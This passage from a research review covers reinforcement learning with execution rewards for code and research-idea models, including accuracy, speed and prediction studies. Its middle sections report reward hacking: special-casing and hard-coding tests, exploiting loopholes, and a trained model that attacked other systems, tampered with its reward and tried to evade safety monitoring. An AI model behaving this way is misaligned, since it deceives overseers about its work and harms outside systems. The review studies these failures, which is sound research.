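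Other controlled studies found less evidence of new abilities. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been "nearly absent", but it also reinforced wrong moves. For all but the smallest model, pass@16 stayed almost flat. "Nearly absent" meant a probability below 5%, and a move at 4% would appear at least once in 128 samples 99.5% of the time. Many of these discoveries could therefore count as sharpening by the standard of Yue and colleagues.

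In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model one or two methods for solving problems in a disguised number system. One method worked forward from the start and the other backward from the result. A model taught both learned from rewards which to use for each problem, and reached at least 95% accuracy on longer problems. Models taught only one leveled off at about 60% or 50% and never learned the other.

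The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, and the mathematics run in the table above stopped at 450. In DELTA, a run of that length after the warm-up would have ended just before the breakthrough. However, training steps differ in size between experiments. Shen and colleagues also trained for up to 5,000 steps without a clear rise in pass@16, so longer training alone does not reliably help.

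### How training gets past the zero

If a model gives a program zero probability, the optimal KL-penalized update keeps it at zero, and in practice much the same is true of programs the model almost never writes. The methods that seem to extend a model's abilities all start with some other source of reward.

Training on easier tasks could help a model learn harder ones. Suppose a program requires ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. The program then works about six times in a million, so GRPO would almost never have a success to learn from. A program with only two such steps works 9% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If practice on the short programs raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the ten-step program works 35% of the time, even though the model was never rewarded for writing one.

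Easier tasks help only if they are the right kind. In DELTA, Sun and colleagues replaced the partial reward with practice on simpler puzzles. Models that practiced recognizing other color patterns later mastered the target family, but those that practiced reading the colors as binary numbers did not, although the two kinds of practice were about equally difficult.

*Combining known skills.* The ten-step example assumes that a model that has learned the steps can also combine them. Yuan and colleagues tested this with functions that transform strings. After reinforcement learning on single functions, their model was good at these but could not combine them. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two, it could also handle longer combinations. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*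 (2026) also found that practicing operations on data structures separately was not enough to teach a model to combine them.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to larger models by linking pairs of existing problems, so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% for one trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Average accuracy does not show whether the models can now solve chains that they could never have solved before.

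When every program in a group fails, some may still pass more tests than others, and a reward for partial credit lets a model trained with GRPO learn from the difference. But passing more tests does not always bring a program closer to a solution. In DELTA's puzzles, a factory that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which acceptance is correct, and improving on it may require a completely different design. This may be why the partial reward in DELTA soon stopped helping. On a harder family of puzzles, it never led to a complete solution.

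Some apparent extension could be sharpening of programs that the base model writes too rarely for its test to detect. Each training step in DELTA used 768 programs, so the 450-step plateau involved about 346,000. A type of program with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear three or four times in such a run, but 128 attempts at one puzzle would almost certainly miss it. Even these few successes can have some effect, because GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. In DELTA, however, a large number of samples was not enough by itself, since training with the pass/fail reward from the start failed.

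Making many attempts can also produce new results after training has finished, as in the neural network search by Gu and colleagues, which never changed the model's weights. The recent work in mathematics also used a lot of computation per problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented an internal model's results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems and very roughly estimate that each took 1 million to 20 million tokens. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, OpenAI's researchers would have to run the model from before that stage on the same problems with the same amount of computation.

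## How do execution rewards change what a model writes?

Execution rewards often first increase the share of programs that run, even when the reward is meant to improve something else. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-32B for writing fast code, but most of the improvement came from programs that had previously failed to compile.

In each task of Jing and colleagues' benchmark, the model must write a faster replacement for a slow, working program. An expert's fast version, which the model does not see, serves as a reference. The correct-and-runnable rate (CRR) is the share of tasks for which the model's program compiles, runs and passes all the tests. They trained the model on 1,413 tasks with GRPO and tested it on 306 tasks of other types. The CRR rose from 11.1% to 54.6%, or from 34 tasks to 167.

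Jing and colleagues report that compilation failures fell from 266 to 131 after training. A second count in their paper, which covers failures to compile or run, fell from 225 to 90, also a drop of 135. They attribute most of the improvement to the model learning to return a complete replacement file that compiles. Many programs may therefore have failed before training because of the form in which the model returned its code.

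The reward gives partial credit for this kind of progress. A failed program gets between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether it contains usable code, compiles and runs to the end. A correct program gets at least 0.15, and more if it is fast. If the slow program takes time *T*ₛ, the expert's takes *T*ₑ and the model's takes *T*, the main part of the reward is

(*T*ₛ − *T*) / (*T*ₛ − *T*ₑ), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

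The reward starts as the fraction of the running-time gap between the slow program and the expert's that the model's program closes. Beating the slow program adds 0.16, and matching the expert's adds another 0.10. If the slow program takes 10 seconds and the expert's takes 2, a 6-second program closes half the gap and gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66.

To find out what the speed reward contributed, Jing and colleagues also trained the model with simpler rewards.

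| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and faster than the slow program | Faster programs as a share of correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Correctness only | 153 | 97 | 63% |
| Running time only | 116 | 97 | 84% |
| Full reward | 167 | 142 | 85% |

Rewarding correctness alone produced 119 of the 133 additional correct programs. The speed reward mainly affected which correct programs the model wrote. Three other versions, each missing one part of the full reward, scored 78–79% in the last column. Every version that rewarded speed scored at least 14 points higher on this measure than the one that rewarded only correctness.

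The differences in the number of correct programs are less reliable. The three incomplete versions solved 121 to 124 tasks, about 30 fewer than the correctness-only version, which lacks all the parts that were removed from them. Removing one small bonus seems unlikely to do more harm than removing the whole speed reward. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, and Jing and colleagues trained only one model per reward.

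The test tasks also come in families of close variants, and the model tended to solve either nearly all of a family or very few of its tasks. Of the 167 correct programs, 141 came from ten families with 143 tasks in total. The model solved only 26 (16%) of the other 163 tasks. In one family, it solved all 19 tasks and beat the slow program on 18, but closed only about 1% of the gap to the expert.

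On a separate benchmark, EffiBench-X, training hardly changed the share of correct programs. On problems the model solved both before and after training, its programs became 3.9% faster on average. The large gain in working programs therefore seems to depend on the format and kind of task used in training, while a little of the tendency to write faster programs carries over.

### Rewarding research ideas

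In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B a more open-ended task. The model read the code of a machine-learning experiment and proposed a change in natural language. A second language model turned the proposal into code, and a cluster of GPUs ran it.

Si and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose improvements to two experiments, with a single prompt for each experiment and groups of 256 or 128 proposals. The first experiment also used GRPO, to train a small model on mathematics, and the reward was that model's best accuracy on validation problems. The second trained a small language model from scratch for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. In both cases, a proposal that failed to run earned zero.

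The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the language-model task. The best reward in each round fluctuated on both tasks without a clear upward trend.

Both averages ended below the unmodified code's scores of 0.480 on the first task and about 0.307 on the second. Failed runs count as zero and pull the averages down, so a drop in failures may explain most of the gain. If every proposal that ran had only matched the unmodified code's score, the whole gain would follow from a rise in the share of proposals that ran, from 53% to 71% on the first task and from 63% to 80% on the second.

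Si and colleagues also describe the second gain as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which include the zeros, so the fall does not mean that the networks that trained successfully became that much better at predicting text.

When Si and colleagues read the proposals, they found a diversity collapse, meaning that the model had narrowed its output to a few kinds of idea. On the language-model task, two simple ideas grew from 51 of 128 proposals at the start to 119 of 128 at the end. One replaced the network's normalization layers with another standard type, and the other averaged the network's weights over the course of training. The odds of a proposal using one of these ideas rose twentyfold over 68 rounds, which is only about 4.5% per round, compounded, so a slight advantage in reward is enough to crowd out almost everything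 else.

The model's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter, although the proposals stayed about the same length. In the first 20 rounds, the proposals with the longest reasoning were less likely to run than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning produced more complex ideas, which the second model failed to implement more often.

If so, the reward partly taught the model which ideas its implementer could handle. A good idea earns zero if the implementer gets it wrong, just as a bad idea does. In another comparison in the study, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the mathematics task ran when it implemented them itself, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 implemented them.

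Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task:

- They added earlier proposals and their results to the prompt, which brought no clear improvement.
- They rewarded longer output, with a bonus of up to 0.3. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward stopped rising. The bonus was about as large as the average accuracy it was supposed to supplement, so it may have distracted from the task.
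- They subtracted a penalty for resembling proposals from the previous round, which has the same purpose as the similarity filter of Khalid and colleagues. The proposals stayed varied and the reward tended upward, but not markedly faster than without the penalty.

They stopped these runs early, so one of the remedies might still help in longer training. Keeping the proposals varied also might not improve the best one, because the additional ideas could all be poor.

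### Searching without training

In the same study, an evolutionary search worked much better. It put earlier results in the prompt and left the models' weights unchanged. In each round, it prompted the models for new combinations of successful ideas and for ideas unlike any earlier ones, gradually shifting toward the combinations.

Within ten rounds, the search found a method that reached 69.4% on the mathematics task, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified code. The best student solution in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the language-model task, the search cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

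The search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than Qwen3-30B, so this result does not show that search is better than reinforcement learning. In a separate test without feedback, the best of 50 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 60.4%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement over the unmodified code. A fair comparison would run the search with Qwen3-30B, or train one of the stronger models.

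The feedback did help the search. On the language-model task, Si and colleagues compared three rounds of search by GPT-5 with the best of an equal number of independent ideas from the same model. The two were about even in the first round, and the search was clearly ahead from the second round on. But over more rounds, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas, while the other two models soon stopped improving.

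### Why average reward favors safe programs

The narrowing follows from what GRPO tries to increase. Suppose a model makes a safe kind of proposal with probability *s* and a bold kind otherwise, and that their average rewards are *a* and *b*. The overall average is

*J* = *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*,

and its derivative with respect to *s* is *a* − *b*. Training therefore makes the safe kind more common whenever its average is higher. How much the rewards vary within each kind has no effect on the direction of the change.

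For example, suppose the safe proposals run 95% of the time and score 0.49 whenever they run. The bold ones run only 40% of the time and usually score 0.45, but one in 50 of those that run scores 0.70. With failures counted as zero, the safe proposals average 0.47 and the bold ones 0.18, so training will eliminate the bold proposals. Yet a batch of 128 bold proposals has a 64% chance of containing at least one that scores 0.70, a score no safe proposal reaches.

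Real proposals show a milder form of this pattern. In GPT-5's search on the language-model task, proposals that only changed existing settings led to an average loss of 3.254, compared with 3.894 for those that introduced new algorithms. Lower loss is better, so an average-reward objective would favor changing settings. But the best new algorithm reached 3.170, while the best settings change reached 3.195. GPT-5 proposed more than five times as many new algorithms as settings changes, which may partly explain why the best result came from a new algorithm.

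Many users want a high average. Somebody who asks for one program and runs it benefits when the model avoids risky designs, so the training by Jing and colleagues suits them well. A researcher who can test 128 ideas and keep one benefits when the model takes risks, because the 127 failures use only computing time. If each test takes weeks in a laboratory, a high average matters to the researcher too.

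A trainer who wants at least one success in *k* attempts could directly reward pass@k, the probability of getting one. For a task with a pass rate of *p*, the derivative of pass@k with respect to *p* is *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹. With *k* = 128, this is about 10 at a pass rate of 2% and practically zero at 20%. Training therefore reinforces passing programs less and less once 128 attempts are almost certain to include one, whereas an ordinary average-reward objective keeps reinforcing them until every attempt passes. A model trained on pass@k may therefore never become reliable on its first attempt.

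### Narrowing without a change in the weights

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, found that a model's proposals can become less varied even when nobody trains the model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly edit the code of a machine-learning experiment in a loop that ran each new version and kept the edit if a chosen metric improved. The model's prompt included a summary of the loop's history.

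He et al. grouped the edits by what they were meant to achieve. Over 500 steps, the number of active groups fell by 50% to 70% on the four tasks they studied. The text of the edits stayed as varied as before, so a filter that compares only the wording of programs would have missed the change. On one task, the variety of edits, measured as entropy, fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between steps 30 and 300, which is like going from about six equally common kinds of edit to about three.

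The narrowing would be harmless if the remaining kinds of edit were the ones that really helped. He and colleagues checked this by testing the edited experiments on related benchmarks that the model never saw. The table shows the gains after 300 steps. "Random edits" came from a fixed collection of the model's own early proposals. The gains on other benchmarks are approximate because they are products of two published averages.

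| Task | Ordinary loop, chosen metric | Ordinary loop, other benchmarks | Random edits, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model (fall in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Prompt optimization (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The ordinary loop gained 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on its own metric as on other benchmarks. Some shortfall is expected, because practice on grade-school arithmetic, for example, may not help as much with harder mathematics. But random edits produced smaller gains on the metric, and 74% to 81% of those gains carried over to the other benchmarks, so the difference between benchmarks probably explains only part of the ordinary loop's shortfall. On the other benchmarks, 300 steps of adapting to results did little better than choosing edits at random.

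To remedy this, He and colleagues propose favoring kinds of edit that have been rare so far, rejecting edits whose purpose resembles that of recent ones, and undoing changes when the results on other benchmarks fall too far behind. With all three measures, the loop retained 79% of its gain on the other benchmarks, up from 44%, and scored almost as well on the chosen metric. The rule for undoing changes uses some of those benchmarks, which could inflate the result, but the figure also rose from 41% to 74% on a further set that no part of the loop had used.

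On their own, the two parts that only encourage variety raised the first figure to 71%. This suggests that the narrowing contributed to the poor transfer. Making the model's output more random had little effect. It produced slightly more varied text, but mostly the same kinds of edit.

### Passing without doing the task

A model can also earn a reward with a program that does not do what the user asked, which is called reward hacking. In reward hacking, the program gets a score it should not get, whereas one-epoch accuracy correctly measures something other than what the user wants. Taucher (2025), writing on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, quotes two examples from an Anthropic system card, a report that accompanies a new model. They are hard-coding, where the program directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing, where the program is not general enough but still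 passes the tests.

A program that passes by special-casing the tests gets the same score as a real solution, and on difficult tasks training can strongly favor such programs. Suppose one program in 1,000 special-cases the tests and 90% of these pass, while 1% of genuine attempts pass. After one round of perfect filtered fine-tuning, 8% of the model's programs will special-case the tests, and after two rounds 89% will. GRPO has a similar bias because it gives a passing program a larger advantage when most of its group fails. The problem is smaller on easier tasks, where more genuine attempts pass.

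A model can inflate its score without intending to cheat. While developing their language-model task, Si and colleagues repeatedly found that proposed changes had let the network see the text it was supposed to predict, a mistake a researcher can make by accident. They rewrote the evaluation so that the network received one token at a time, and on the mathematics task they kept the scoring code where the implementing model could not change it.

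Researchers often detect the problem by holding back some tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while the hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

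Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, but it also includes other failures. Making features work together is harder than making each one work alone, so an agent can fail at it without exploiting the tests. The gap does show that passing the visible tests was a poor guide to whether the software worked.

Training with rewards seems to make models exploit loopholes more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on coding and other tasks whose instructions or scoring left loopholes. All of the models exploited some loopholes, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. The study also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models did this.

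The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on whether researchers count all attempts or only cheating that earns a reward. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of training episodes in a large group of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Cheating here means getting answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Attempts were far more common, with a second model flagging them in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes in the environments that the newest models shared.

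The rate of rewarded cheating matters most for what a model learns, because training reinforces only what earns a reward. Even a low rate of 0.06% amounts to 600 rewarded cases in a million episodes, and it excludes any cheating that the second model missed. Special-casing the visible tests does not count as cheating under the definition if the model uses only the materials it was given.

Models cheat much more often on tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of another Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports results on coding problems that were impossible to solve as stated. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and still cheated on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% with that instruction. Because cheating was the only way to pass, these rates reveal little about how often the models cheat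 in ordinary use.

Automatic detection can be precise for exploits that researchers already know. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a study of how exploits pass from one coding agent to another, inspected 400 submissions that its criterion had labeled as reward hacking, 200 for each of two exploits, and confirmed every one. False alarms are therefore rare, but the criterion may still miss some cases, and it could miss a new exploit entirely.

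### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as concealing its aims. The tasks came from the environments the company uses to train its products. Repairing the flawed tests that a model has learned to exploit therefore might not end the damage. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic did not consider the model dangerous, because standard safety tests could still detect the misbehavior.

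Telling the model in its training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable almost eliminated the more blatant misbehavior. This method, called inoculation prompting, makes sense because training raises the probability of a rewarded program given its prompt. Rewarding a cheat when the prompt asks for an honest solution also rewards disobedience, which can strengthen a general tendency to disregard what people want, whereas the same program is consistent with the instructions if the prompt permits cheating.

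Inoculation is meant to keep misbehavior from spreading, but it doesn't fix the tests. The model can still learn to cheat when the prompt allows it, and developers have to rely on the model to behave differently under other prompts. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic already uses the method to train Claude.

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model left its assigned environment and attacked other systems to obtain the answers. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack in these tests.

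The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when it could not gain a reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or to sabotage research. Its misbehavior would therefore have been hard to detect with ordinary safety tests.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible contributor to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. The comparison with the starting model supports this, but the model that cheated in training had also received more reinforcement learning. Training the starting model for the same length on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the effect of the cheating from that of the additional training.

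This experiment is also evidence about how far learning from rewards can generalize. The networks and image transformations in earlier sections gave mixed results on tasks the model had received no scores for. Here, the training affected behavior in simulations quite unlike the original tasks. The model carried over a tendency to do whatever a grader would reward, rather than knowledge of how to write better programs.

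Anthropic found a less severe case in the regular training of Claude Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks had a login screen but supplied no password, so the model could earn a reward by guessing one. In new tests with the same obstacle, Mythos 5.1 and every other Claude model tested tried to guess the password in every run. Anthropic's audit found that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged cheating or made it easy. The company removed them from future training until it could improve them.

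Anthropic had checked new environments for such flaws, but with older models that were not capable enough to find them. It now gives the checking models much more computation per task, and they find more of the exploits that stronger models would discover later. However, Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 statement on security incidents that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

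## Can a model trained on outcomes predict them, and what do its internals show?

A model "internalizes" execution results in the strongest sense if receiving scores for only its own programs also makes it better at predicting how other programs will do. The programs it writes can't show whether this has happened, because writing programs and judging them are different tasks for a language model.

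### Writing and judging

Reward training changes *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a program given a request. A judgment is a different output for a different prompt. The model receives two programs, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and its answer depends on

*p*("the first is better" | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂).

This probability does not appear in the policy gradient. Training may still change it, because the same weights produce both outputs, but not necessarily in the right direction. In the worked example with plain and residual networks, the model ended up writing residual networks 99.9% of the time, but it could still answer at random when a user asks it to compare the two kinds.

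A model may also recognize working programs even if it rarely writes them. Suppose 20% of its attempts work, and it can always tell whether a program works. If it makes ten attempts and picks one that it judges to work, it will return a working program about 89% of the time.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes two ways to test whether a model understands what it can produce. One is to have it select the right answer from several candidates, and the other is to ask it questions about its own output. For code, the first test could be choosing the better of two programs, and the second could be predicting what a program the model has just written will print.

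Models have often done poorly on such tests. Gu (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, studied wrong programs that a model is fairly likely to write and that pass weak checks, such as compiling. Most models accepted many of these programs as correct and often predicted the output a correct program would have produced. They were often less likely to repair such a program than to write a correct one from scratch. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that advanced reasoning models also often struggle to assess their own solutions, even when they can produce good ones.

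An experimenter can also look for knowledge of the scores without asking the model anything. Solving the formula for the best possible update under a KL penalty for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β log [*p*\*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*.

The last term is the same for every program, so the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's would rank all programs by their scores. The trained model's probability alone would not, because a common mediocre design can remain more probable than a rare excellent one. Real training only approximates this result, and may be far off for programs the model never sampled. The test would therefore be most informative on programs by other authors. For a loop with a fixed threshold, like the one Khalid and colleagues used, even perfect training would only separate programs above the threshold from those below it.

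### How well models predict results

Several studies have directly tested whether language models can predict outcomes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, 2026) had existing language models compare programs that AI agents had written for machine-learning competitions. Wen, Si and colleagues (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas wins on most of the benchmarks in a paper. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026) trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on a similar task, with one benchmark at a time. Akhauri, Song and colleagues (*Regression Language Models for Code*, 2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model to read code and output a number, such as memory use,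 running time or a network's accuracy.

| Prediction | Comparison | Result | Measured results used as training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two machine-learning programs | 50.8% for choosing the more complex one | 61.5% | None |
| Better of two research ideas, over several benchmarks | 51.9% for the model before fine-tuning | 77.0% | 6,000 pairs |
| Better of two research ideas, on one benchmark | 20.1% for the model before fine-tuning | 77.1% | About 10,000 pairs |
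| Order of neural networks by accuracy | 71% of pairs for a graph neural network | 73% of pairs | Measurements of many programs and networks |

The last row converts Kendall's rank correlation τ into the share of pairs in the right order, which is (1 + τ)/2 if there are no ties. Akhauri and colleagues' model averaged a τ of 0.461 across five families of network designs. FLAN, an earlier specialized method, averaged 0.459, so the new model matched it without hand-designed features.

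The two middle rows use a stricter scoring rule. Wen et al. and Mule et al. presented every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first idea shown scores zero. A model that picks an idea arbitrarily but sticks with it in both orders scores 50% on average.

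This makes the gains from fine-tuning hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a score of 51.9% could still reflect some knowledge. For example, if GPT-4.1 had changed its answer when the order changed in 30% of pairs, it would have been right in 74% of the others. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to ignore the order. Mule and colleagues found that their trained models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time.

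Much of the knowledge behind the 77% must also come from text. The 6,000 labels carry at most 6,000 bits, far too few to describe the methods the model compares. Training on the same labels raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent research. Their system also searched for and summarized related papers published before June 2024. Every test pair included an idea from after that cutoff.

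Wen and colleagues' system did better than human experts on 45 pairs about language models, but the difference could easily be chance. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%), and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). The best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, would have been right on 27 (60.0%). On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, whose results the model could not have read, the system was right on 21 (64%), but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 47% to 78%.

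Zheng and colleagues state that they "internalize execution priors", but they did not train any model on the results. Their best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, relied on its earlier training, probably a mixture of text and reinforcement learning. Given only the task description and the code, it was 56.7% accurate. On a smaller sample, accuracy rose to 61.3% when the model was also given a written report on the dataset, which GPT-5.1 produced from the output of an analysis script. With a report on an unrelated dataset, accuracy was 56.8%, so the content of the report mattered.

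An accuracy of 61.5% is better than it sounds, because even running the programs and comparing their validation scores identified the one with the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. The language model thus achieved about half of a full run's advantage over guessing, in seconds instead of hours. It was less useful for longer lists. Given five programs, it picked the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the rank correlation was only 0.22.

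Even a weak predictor can save time if the final decision depends on a real run. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that wrote ten candidates at each step and used the model's predictions to choose one to run. On five tasks, it reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time an ordinary agent took.

Predictions of memory use and running time vary in the same way. Across Python solutions to many programming problems, Akhauri and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.9 between predicted and measured memory use. Part of this correlation comes from differences between the problems, since some need much more memory than others. Among solutions to the same problem, the typical correlation was about 0.54. For two solutions to one problem, the model predicted 5,488 and 10,490 bytes, and the solutions used 5,464 and 9,672.

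GPT-5 did worse than this small model on all four datasets in the comparison, even when its prompt included about 50 programs with their measurements. Training can use far more examples than fit in a prompt. The small model also shows that a model can predict a program's measurements without being able to write one, since it outputs only numbers.

### The same labels as examples and as rewards

Mule and colleagues compared two ways of using measured results to teach prediction. A model trained to imitate the correct label scored 77.1%. A model trained with rewards to write out its reasoning and a prediction scored 72.7%. It received +3 for a right prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus a small reward for the format. Training the model on 170 pairs with explanations taken from papers before the reward training led to a score of 71.4%.

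On the separate test set from Wen and colleagues, the order was reversed. Imitation reached 63.4%, reward training alone 65.9%, and the best version with both explanations and rewards 67.5%. The rewards may have taught the models something slightly more general, but the models also differed in whether they had to write out their reasoning.

That reasoning was often worthless. The model trained on rewards alone stopped explaining its choices partway through training. When the researchers penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before each prediction. The version that scored best on the separate test set sometimes justified a choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A model can earn a reward for its final prediction even if its explanation is false or irrelevant.

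All these experiments except Zheng and colleagues' trained models on prediction itself, as *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* did, so they don't test the strongest reading.

### Prediction before and after reward training

That test requires measuring prediction before and after a model trains only on generation. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in mathematics. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to solve problems, then had them judge whether another model's solutions were correct. For comparison, they trained separate copies with rewards for judging whether their own answers were correct.

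| Model size | Judging accuracy before training | After rewards for solving | After rewards for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The average change from training on solving was almost exactly zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that better generation does not bring better judgment, but their largest model gained 4.4 points from learning to solve problems, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to judge. Larger models may transfer more between the two tasks, although one model is not enough to establish this.

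Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger. The models trained only on judging solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained on solving. The largest judging model also used about a quarter as many tokens per solution as the largest solving model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgment detects its own mistakes earlier and generates less text on unproductive checks.

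In the closest test for code, *CodeRL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on about 27,000 programming problems, using a pass/fail reward. They measured the average share of problems the models solved on three benchmarks, and how often the models correctly predicted the output of a given Python function.

| Model | Problems solved, before → after | Outputs predicted, before → after |
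|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.8% → 60.9% | 60.8% → 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.9% → 30.9% | 40.7% → 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 33.5% → 33.5% | 31.1% → 28.0% |

The one model that improved at writing programs also gained 5.2 points at prediction. Two others got worse at prediction, but they had not improved at writing programs on average either, so they don't test whether getting better at writing programs improves prediction. The 5.2-point gain is the best evidence here for the strongest reading, but it is modest and comes from one model.

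Two other reinforcement learning methods applied to the same Qwen model left its prediction accuracy at 61.0% and 58.7%, close to its starting level. Both also lowered its average score on writing programs.

Training the model to predict execution had a much larger effect. In CodeRL+, Jiang and colleagues rewarded the model for predicting the final value of each variable in programs that had failed during training. Its accuracy at predicting outputs rose to 85.0%, and the share of problems it solved rose to 63.7%. Evidently, a model trained only on a pass-or-fail reward misses most of what it could learn about execution.

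As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model trained on the accuracies of its own neural networks can predict the accuracies of others. The test would take little compute, because the loops have already produced hundreds of networks with measured scores, but the experimenter would have to exclude those that the trained model had imitated.

### Reading program states from a model's activations

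A model may represent information internally that doesn't appear in its answers. As the model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations or hidden states. Researchers often examine these with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes to test whether a model can learn how programs behave from text alone. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 random programs. Each program controlled a robot on an 8 by 8 grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, and put down a marker. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the five resulting grids. The training text therefore included some execution results, but never the states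 in between.

After training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's hidden states partway through a program to predict the robot's position, its direction, and whether it was facing an obstacle. Probes with more layers did better, but the hidden states might contain only a record of the commands so far, which the probes might have learned to execute.

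To distinguish these possibilities, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and recalculated where the robot would have been. They then trained new probes to predict these alternative positions from the same hidden states. If the model stored only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the original ones.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
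|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

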